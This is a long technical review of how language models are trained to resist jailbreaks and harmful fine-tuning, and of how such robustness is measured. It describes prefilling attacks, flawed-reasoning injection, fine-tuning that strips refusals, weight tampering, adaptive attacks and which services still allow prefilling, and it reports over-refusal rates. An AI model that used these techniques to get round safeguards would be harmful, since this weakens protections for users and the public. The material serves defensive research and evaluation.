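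The Astra card's section on training mentions reinforcement learning and safety policies but gives no reward formula, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety. The evaluations now also score what the model does when it uses software on a user's behalf.

OpenAI still uses refusals, and its account of Astra's development lists "post-trained model refusals" as one layer of protection alongside classifiers and misuse detection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes the improvement to dedicated robustness training, so safe-completions alone were evidently not enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it can make the model refuse more readily for users it considers high-risk, which means Astra's decisions depend on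 who is asking as well as on what the answer would contain.

This behaviour can also change between versions of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's system-level biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier models had refused more often under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

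### Safe-completions after a harmful prefix

Yuan and colleagues did not test prefilling, but their reward suggests how a model trained on it might respond. Suppose an answer begins "Sure, here is" and already contains one minor harmful detail. If the model stops there and offers a safe alternative, the answer might score 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a reward of 0.28. If it continues to full instructions, the reward is 0. The later tokens still affect the score, so Young's zero-gradient theorem doesn't apply, and the objective favours recovery.

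As with RLHF in general, however, the model may get little practice at abandoning a harmful answer it has begun, because it seldom samples a harmful opening. Safe-completion training might help somewhat, because many of its answers begin helpfully and then have to withhold a detail. A model trained only to comply or refuse rarely needs to do this. But withholding a detail after reasoning about the policy is different from abandoning an answer that an attacker has started. Prefilling both models in the controlled pair with harmful openings would show whether the practice carries over.

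### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

Developers can give a model practice at recovering from mistakes by starting some of its sampled answers badly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its method, RECAP, supplies a flawed beginning to the reasoning and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway.

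They began by measuring how easily supplied reasoning steers a model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning gave safe answers to 72.2% of StrongREJECT requests. When it had to continue from 200 words of reasoning by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to 35.1%. The small model's rate rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the large model's reasoning.

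RECAP gives the model misleading reasoning to continue from. For harmful requests, the reasoning comes from a weakly aligned model and leads towards compliance. For harmless requests, it comes from an over-cautious model and leads towards refusal. Following the reasoning earns a low reward in both cases, so the model can't succeed by always refusing.

For each request, the algorithm samples a group of $G$ continuations and scores their final answers. A continuation with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

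$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes a continuation's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The loss covers only the tokens after the supplied reasoning, just as it covers only the tokens after the harmful prefix in a recovery example.

If one of four continuations recovers and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful continuation has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. If all four fail, the algorithm discards the request because their rewards are equal. The model must therefore sometimes recover on its own before RECAP can make recovery more common. Supervised training doesn't require this, because each recovery example includes the refusal.

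Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. For plain reinforcement learning, the model was trained with the same data and algorithm but without the supplied reasoning.

| Test | Original | SFT | Plain reinforcement learning | RECAP |
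|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: safe | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT after flawed reasoning: safe | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak: safe | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest: helpful | 90.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH500: correct | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

With plain reinforcement learning, the model did almost perfectly on the ordinary StrongREJECT test but was still clearly vulnerable when given flawed reasoning. RECAP almost removed this weakness. Its improvement on WildJailbreak is more informative because those prompts included no supplied reasoning. RECAP also avoided the extra over-refusal that SFT and plain reinforcement learning caused in this model. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP improved safety by a similar amount, but its XSTest score was no better than plain reinforcement learning's.

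The supplied reasoning has to be misleading for this to work. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with none, probably because it could earn the reward by following along. Supplying misleading reasoning for every harmful request also worked less well than supplying it for half, since the model got no practice at starting safely on its own. Longer prefixes generally helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined.

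When an attacker replaced all of the trained Llama model's reasoning with flawed reasoning, the model still gave safe answers to 98.1% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 70.3% for a baseline trained with plain reinforcement learning. In a repeated version of the attack, the attacker told the model to ignore its previous reasoning and inserted the flawed text again. After three rounds, the model was safe 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the baseline.

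In these attacks, however, the model still wrote its entire reply itself. A model that can reject bad reasoning may still continue a prefilled reply. RECAP's algorithm could include harmful prefixes in the reply without changing its formula, provided the reward favored abandoning the prefix and answering safely.

### On-policy self-distillation

RECAP assigns one score to everything the model writes after the supplied reasoning. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, give the model a target at every token instead. Their method, OPSA, uses two copies of the same model. The student, which is the copy in training, writes an answer to a request. The teacher, which stays frozen, reads the same request and answer with an added safety instruction $c$. At each token, the student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

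$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "I" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, while the teacher, with the instruction, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that token, a KL divergence, is about 1.15, and it would be zero if the probabilities matched. For harmless requests, the teacher's instruction is to be helpful, which discourages over-refusal. The student never sees either instruction, so the behaviour has to come from its weights. The experiments gave equal weight to this KL divergence and the one in the opposite direction.

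The method depends on an instruction that makes the teacher safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a test of three instructions on three models, a higher rate always led to a less harmful student. Three points per model is a small sample, but the measure takes little compute because it needs no training.

Unlike a refusal-only loss, this loss covers the text that follows a harmful opening, whenever the student writes one. The starting models often did. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, gave harmful answers to 83.2% of HarmBench requests. A model that already refuses nearly every request would write few harmful openings, so OPSA, like RLHF, would have few to train on.

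Even with a loss at every token, the training signal may also be weak late in an answer. On 500 harmful examples, the gap between the instructed teacher and the original Qwen3-0.6B peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Apparently, the teacher mostly continues a harmful answer once it has started.

Even so, OPSA did well against prefilling. Fu and colleagues compared it with ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on refusals the model itself wrote under a safety instruction. The table gives attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests. The R1 models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

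| Model | Prefilling: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA | PAIR: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 49.5% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 48.8% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

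OPSA resisted prefilling attacks better than ThinkSafe on every model but resisted PAIR less well on three of the five. Better control over the opening tokens may not help if PAIR's rewording prevents the model from detecting that the request is harmful. Compared with ThinkSafe, OPSA also reduced over-refusal by 2.9 percentage points on average and raised scores on mathematics, science and coding tests by 3.0 points. But results varied by model, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after OPSA, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

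Fu and colleagues attribute these gains to training on the student's own samples. But OPSA also trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, where ThinkSafe uses a single word, and it used a search to find its safety instruction, which ThinkSafe did not. Training on stored answers with the same teacher and instruction would show how much the student's own samples contribute.

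### Deciding before the reply

If the opening tokens determine most answers, developers can also train the model to use those tokens to state an explicit decision. *ShallowDefend* has the model write one line about the user's intent, then COMPLY or REFUSE on a second line, and then the reply. The method is meant to counter attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

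In the main version, a rule computes the reward. The final turn earns 1 if its label matches the correct one for the conversation and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise. The correct label is known in advance because each training conversation grew from a harmful or a harmless starting prompt. The rule takes little compute and avoids the errors of a judge model, but it doesn't assess the reply's content. It restores the choice between complying and refusing that safe-completions were meant to replace, and it gives no credit for a useful partial answer. Another version uses a classifier to judge the reply and adds a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT.

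The label can control the reply because the model writes the reply after it. When the researchers forced the label to REFUSE, even untrained models gave a safe reply every time. Training only the tokens up to the decision also worked, though it increased over-refusal. The decision was the most important part of the format. Without that line, the trained model was less safe than the original against human-written attacks, while removing the assessment did much less damage.

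The next table shows average safety across five sets of multi-turn attacks. XSB is another test of over-refusal. "Format only" means the model received the main version's instructions but no training.

| Model | Version | Safe | XSTest over-refusal | XSB over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| | Format only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| | Label reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
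| | Classifier reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| | Format only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| | Label reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| | Classifier reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Both rewards made the models much safer than the format alone, but the loss in helpfulness was larger than the modest one *ShallowDefend* describes. With the label reward, XSTest over-refusal doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen, and both models refused over half of the XSB requests. The classifier reward caused less over-refusal on Qwen but not consistently on Llama, so allowing a safe redirection doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

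*ShallowDefend* also tested harmful prefixes placed after the decision, by forcing the label to REFUSE and then supplying the first few tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model withstood short prefixes and weakened gradually as they grew longer, but on Qwen the benefit of training almost disappeared with longer prefixes. *ShallowDefend* considers only attackers who control the user's messages, which is reasonable for a hosted service without prefilling. To protect a model with downloadable weights, training would also have to include harmful text after the decision, and the reward would have to check that the rest of the reply was safe.

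## Protecting safety training during later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data after safety training, and this can undo the models' refusals even when the data is harmless. The losses in this section apply during that fine-tuning, so they work only if whoever runs it uses them.

### Why a few steps are enough

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64, and measured the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. When answering a harmful request, the aligned model assigns an opening token like "Sure" a much lower probability than the tokens that follow it, so the opening token gets a larger gradient.

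Fine-tuning makes its largest updates on the opening tokens, where safety training had also made its largest changes. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on harmless data did much of its damage just as early. After ten steps on conversation summaries, the model gave harmful answers to 22.1% of harmful requests, and a full run of over 600 steps raised this only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the large updates to the opening tokens also disrupt the refusals stored at the same positions.

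### A separate constraint for each position

Their remedy is a fine-tuning loss that limits how far each token can move from the aligned model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the gradient is that of ordinary SFT multiplied by

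$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, $w_t$ approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary SFT plus a constant. When $\beta_t$ is large, the loss at that position approaches

$$2\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

This is zero once the target token is at least as probable as it was under the aligned model, so training stops raising its probability. If the probability falls below that level, the loss raises it again. Suppose fine-tuning has made "Sure" ten times as likely as before. With $\beta_t=0.1$, the next update keeps 89% of its strength, but with $\beta_t=2$ it keeps only 2%.

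The constraint makes a harmful token's probability rise more slowly but never lowers it. It also has no effect at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical and $w_t$ is 1 for any $\beta_t$. Qi and colleagues therefore increased the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 29.1% without this warm-up and 4.6% with it.

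They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Each row of the table describes separate fine-tuning runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score is accuracy for GSM8k (a set of school mathematics problems) and word overlap with a reference answer for the other two tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers: SFT | Harmful answers: constrained | Task score: before | Task score: SFT | Task score: constrained |
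|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

On GSM8k, the constraint reduced the improvement from fine-tuning by about a quarter, though it did not reduce Gemma-7B's improvement. When Qi and colleagues used the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the rate of harmful answers reached 86.2% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The protection therefore came from the stronger constraint on the first five tokens, which is good evidence that the damage also occurs there.

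The constraint was less effective in later tests. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the harmful fine-tuning on three models. With the constraint, the rate of harmful answers reached 25.2% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.1% on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 88% to 95% under ordinary SFT. The constraint often protected less when the harmful text came later in the training answers, where $\beta_t$ is small.

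An and colleagues' own loss compares the aligned model with a copy that harmful fine-tuning has already broken, to find harmful tokens at any position. If the aligned model gives a token $q$ times the probability that the broken copy does, the loss shrinks that token's update to about $2q/(1+q)$ of its usual size when $q$ is below 1, and leaves it at full size otherwise. At $q=0.1$, 18% of the update remains. This kept the rate of harmful answers between 1.8% and 3.9% on the three models, but they warn that the method may miss kinds of harm that the broken copy never learned.

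### Whether guarding the opening conflicts with deep alignment

Protecting the first five tokens of a response during later fine-tuning preserves safety where it is already concentrated, whereas deep alignment tries to make the model depend less on those tokens. *ShallowDefend* supports keeping safety concentrated in a few early tokens, arguing that controlling them is useful if an explicit decision replaces the fragile refusal phrase.

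Recovery training changes what a model learns during safety training, and the constraint limits what later fine-tuning can change, so the two can be used together. Qi and colleagues tested this combination. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, their recovery-trained model gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time with ordinary SFT and 5.2% with the constraint. The original model's rate with the constraint was about the same, so recovery training neither interfered with the constraint nor clearly added to its protection.

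But these rates come from answers without a harmful prefix. The constraint is weak beyond the fifth token, so fine-tuning could erase a model's ability to recover from a harmful opening while leaving its initial refusals intact. Prefilling the constrained models' answers with harmful prefixes after fine-tuning would show whether this happens.

Tightening the constraint at every position is impractical. With $\beta_t=2$ throughout, harmful answers fell to 0.5%, but GSM8k accuracy dropped to 2.1%, far below its level before fine-tuning. Protecting later tokens without an unacceptable drop in accuracy requires a loss that applies constraints more selectively.

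### PACT: constraining selected words

PACT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, selects tokens by identity instead of position. It uses their list of 50 safety tokens. The weight $V(v)$ of each token $v$ is its score from that selection, the average amount by which the aligned model gives it more probability than the base model does. At each position, the aligned model's probabilities and these weights define a target over the 50 tokens:

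$$p^*(v)\propto V(v)\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

PACT adds a term to the SFT loss equal to three times the average KL divergence from this target to the fine-tuned model's predictions for the same tokens. The weights strengthen some of the aligned model's preferences as well as preserving them. If the aligned model gives "I" and "or" equal probability and "I" has three times the weight of "or", the target makes "I" three times as likely as "or".

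However, the aligned model is an unreliable guide on harmful training examples, because it is given the same harmful answer as the model in training and may stop favouring a refusal after a few harmful tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore mix its logits with a second set, which the same aligned model computes from the answer so far without the request. The second set gets more weight when the model in training spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which they interpret as uncertainty about refusing. Their formula keeps this weight between 27% and 73% in the opening positions and reduces it later in the answer.

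The test of PACT mixed 500 harmful examples into 4,500 GSM8k problems. The table gives GSM8k accuracy and the share of HarmBench requests that produced harmful answers. The middle columns show the results for Qi and colleagues' loss.

| Model | SFT: accuracy | SFT: harmful | Position constraint: accuracy | Position constraint: harmful | PACT: accuracy | PACT: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
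| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 94.5% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 87.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.4% | 77.0% | 43.7% | 34.5% | 44.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.7% | 86.0% | 78.6% | 42.5% | 79.8% | 14.5% |

PACT was much safer than the position constraint on all four models, although on Qwen the rate of harmful answers was still well above the original 7.0%. On Qwen, the position constraint also eliminated all the benefit of fine-tuning on GSM8k. The constraint's settings may have been a poor fit for this experiment, because Qi and colleagues chose them for batches of 64 examples and Wang and colleagues trained in batches of two.

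An ablation suggests that the choice of tokens to penalize matters less than the paper's title implies. On a news classification task with 10% harmful data, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of HarmBench answers harmful. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%. Correcting the aligned model's guidance by mixing in the predictions made without the request then reduced it to 10.5%. This correction produced most of the gain and might work just as well with a penalty on every token, but Wang and colleagues did not test that combination.

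### SAFEHOLD: supervising the whole refusal

A model that starts to refuse usually finishes the refusal, which is why protecting the opening of a response can work. Harmful fine-tuning can break this pattern. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful code examples without any defence. For 32 test requests, the model still put more than 90% of its probability on refusal openings. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content anyway.

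Their defence, SAFEHOLD, therefore trains the complete refusal. The provider keeps eight harmful requests $x_i$ and one standard refusal $r$, separate from the customer's data. Every update minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big]-\frac{1}{8|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x_i).$$

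The first term fits the model to the customer's data. The second compares only the predictions for the first token of an answer, and the third is SFT on the whole refusal. The method doesn't have to identify which customer examples are harmful, so it can run even when all of them are harmful.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 general harmful examples and tested them on three sets of harmful coding requests. The average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defence, 47.4% with the best of five other defences and 23.1% with SAFEHOLD. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 52.0%, so fine-tuning with SAFEHOLD made them refuse harmful coding requests that they had previously answered.

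Each safety term did much worse alone. The first-token term left attack success at 71.9%, and the refusal term left it at 43.3%. Combining the first-token term with training on just the first word of the refusal left attack success at 61.7%, so supervising the later words accounts for much of the full method's success.

The results depend heavily on the weight of the refusal term. Halving the weight raises average attack success across all models and tests to 48.5%, and doubling it raises the average to 37.6%. Tian and colleagues compared these weights on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so those results may make the chosen weight look better than it is.

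The defended models were also surprisingly useful. They solved 48.4% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, compared with 42.0% for the original models, although the harmful examples were not coding lessons. The defended models refused only 2.7% of harmless XSTest questions. This result is hard to compare with that of the undefended models, which oddly refused 59.0% of those questions while complying with nearly all the harmful coding requests.

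SAFEHOLD's safety terms are still refusal-only losses. They give the model practice at finishing a refusal, but none at abandoning a harmful answer.

### Who has to apply the loss

All these methods suit a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers, using data the customer supplies and a loss the company chooses. Qi and colleagues proposed their constraint for services of this kind and used OpenAI's as the example. OpenAI is now closing that service, and according to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access to new fine-tuning in May 2026. Remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

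Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the fine-tuning loss. A well-meaning developer could use a constraint to avoid accidentally damaging the model's safety, but an attacker can run ordinary SFT, because the constraint leaves nothing in the released weights to stop them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about every defence that operates during or after fine-tuning, and concludes that open-weight models need protection built in before release.

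Safety training is still weakly protected against later fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models by altering their weights or internal activations, trying 40 settings for each attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while reducing the general knowledge score by no more than a tenth. The 21 included versions of Llama-3-8B that developers had hardened with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training.

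## Measuring robustness, lost capability and over-refusal

Sheshadri and colleagues found that prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B without added safety training succeeded 48.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues measured 54.7%, and Zou and colleagues measured 84.9%. The teams used different prefixes and judges, and their figures differ by more than the gap between many competing defences. Measurements of lost capability and over-refusal are just as sensitive to the choice of test.

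### What counts as a successful attack

Most papers count requests, not answers. With $n$ harmful requests, up to $K$ answers to each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(x_i,y_{it})=1\text{ for some }t\le K\big],$$

where $y_{it}$ is the $t$-th answer to request $x_i$. The tester chooses the requests, the judge and $K$.

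The choice of judge alone can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied three judges to eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which translates requests into less widely used languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model following StrongREJECT's grading instructions. When the researchers read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

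A search for refusal phrases usually counts the gibberish from a model trained with rerouting as a successful attack, while a harm classifier usually counts it as a failed one. Switching between these scoring methods could therefore reverse the ranking of rerouting and training on recovery examples, even if neither model changes.

An output can also contain a refusal phrase and still be harmful. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that several reasoning models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successful attacks, whereas a search of the whole output for refusal phrases would have counted them as safe.

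Even a fairly accurate judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let $q$ be the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $b$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, the expected measured rate is

$$aq+b(1-q).$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $q=0.5$ for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 46% for the first model if $a=0.76$ and $b=0.16$ on its answers, and 60% for the second if $a=0.90$ and $b=0.30$ on its answers.

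For a well-defended model, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. With $q=0.01$, $a=0.90$ and $b=0.05$, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about five percentage points of that are false alarms. Gaps of two points, such as those between recovery examples, DOOR and W-DOOR, are small enough for judge errors to matter.

### Repeated attempts

If each answer to a request is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p=0.01$, this is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison that reported 89% success for a method with 392 answers per request to choose from and 31% for a method with only one.

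Two models with the same rate of harmful answers on a single attempt can differ widely over many attempts. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to every request with probability 0.2, while another does so with probability 0.4 for half the requests and never for the rest. Both have a single-attempt rate of 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model will have given a harmful answer to nearly all the requests and the second to about half. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they made Llama 2's sampling more random. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of requests that got a harmful answer within 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of getting one on each attempt.

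An ordinary refusal test, which sends each request once, would miss this risk. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests with no attack. The model gave no harmful answers when each request was sent once. When they sent each request 100 times at a standard sampling setting, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to half the requests. That share was 42% in a rough manual check and 100% in the search for refusal phrases, partly because the search counted incoherent answers as harmful.

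The requests used to test attacks may be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study and found questions such as how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. They judged that only one of ten requests about politics clearly violated the policy it was meant to break. Such questions count as successes for an attack even if the model would have answered them without it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore compares each attack success rate with the model's rate of unsafe answers without an attack.

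The success of a prefilling attack depends on the wording of the prefix as well as its length. Across six recent models, Struppek and colleagues measured average success rates of 19.6% for prefixes that expressed generic agreement, 47.1% for those that also named the requested topic, and 73.7% for the most effective kind they tried. Zou and colleagues used generic sentences, so their low success rates after rerouting came from one of the weaker versions of the attack.

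### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Robustness is about the best attack available to an attacker. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks within the attacker's means, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\text{ASR}(A).$$

A test with a few fixed attacks gives only a lower bound on the highest success rate an attack could achieve. Training can block those attacks without lowering that maximum, especially if the attacks predate the defence or resemble its training data.

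*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how loose that bound can be. The researchers chose 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and adapted automated attacks to each one. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences. They also ran a contest with over 500 people, who together succeeded every time on a subset of the tasks, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the judge.

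Most of the 12 defences were prompts, filters or protections against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. Only representation rerouting trained a model against producing harmful answers, and the adapted attack succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. The study therefore does not show how well recovery examples or decoupled refusal training would resist such attacks. It also gave attackers generous computing resources, so it shows that working attacks exist but not how much computing an ordinary user would need to carry them out.

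Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Both findings seem to apply to language models, since fail-closed training, which searches again in every round, protected Llama-3-8B against attacks on the request but not against prefilling.

Attackers can also adapt prefixes to a particular model. Struppek and colleagues placed 23 kinds of generic prefix in the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and at least one worked on only 25% of requests. A prefix written for that model worked on 92.2%, and the researchers say it took little effort to design.

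Attackers can also combine attacks that look weak separately. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best generic prefix succeeded on about 32% of requests, but for 75% of requests at least one of the prefixes worked. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting this combined success rate, along with how much an attack's success rate at its best setting exceeds its average across settings.

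### Who can still prefill

A prefilling test measures a direct threat only where users can write the start of the model's answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended the technique to developers for controlling format and keeping Claude in character. Anthropic's newer models no longer allow it. According to the migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, prefilling returns an error on that model, as it did on Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's API will not continue a partly written answer either, according to a post in the developer-forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, though this is weaker evidence than documentation.

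Other services offer the feature openly. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion* described it as a beta function in 2024, and LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* also lists Mistral as a provider that supports it. Huawei Cloud (2026) offers the feature for DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model hosted on its platform.

People who run open-weight models themselves don't need such a service. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 of these models from six developers on 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as successful only when two judges agreed. When the attacker could try every kind of prefix, nearly all the models gave harmful answers to close to 100% of the requests, and larger models were generally no safer.

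The baseline was unusually fair because each unmodified request was sent 115 times, to match the number of prefixes. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests without a prefix, so prefilling was hardly needed. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without a prefix, and prefilling caused most of its harmful answers.

For open-weight models, the prefilling rate measures an attack that users can carry out today. For Claude, it is a more indirect measure of whether the model would recover if another attack or an unlucky choice of token produced a harmful opening.

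### Detecting lost ability

Capability loss is the difference between the original and trained models' scores on the same harmless tasks. The most common tests are multiple-choice, such as HellaSwag and MMLU. A tester can score them by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, without generating any text. Scored this way, they show whether knowledge has survived but miss refusals, broken text and errors that build up over a long answer. For example, Le and colleagues tested a rerouted model and got very different results from answer letters and free writing.

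Errors in long answers build up quickly. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model independently has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it solves 61% of such problems. At 98% per step, it solves only 36%, although a test of single steps would show a drop of just one percentage point.

Win rates such as AlpacaEval's are based on complete answers, so they can reflect refusals and gibberish. They also depend on which errors the judge detects and which styles it rates highly. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had small models rate answers from 1 to 10. Inserting errors into the reasoning lowered the average rating from 8.33 to 3.80 when Qwen3-8B was the judge, but only from 7.88 to 6.76 with Llama 2. Rewriting answers in a fearful tone while keeping the information lowered Qwen3's ratings by 1.95 points. Benchmarks normally use stronger judges, but a change in tone caused by safety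 training can still look like a loss of ability, and damage to the model's reasoning can still go undetected.

Mathematics problems with one correct answer are better at detecting faulty reasoning, but a refusal is scored as a wrong answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave refusal training to a Llama-3 model whose safety training another developer had removed. Afterwards, the model refused 95.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its accuracy score alone would have suggested that it had lost almost all its mathematical ability. When the researchers used different harmless data in the same kind of training, the model refused 1.0% of the problems.

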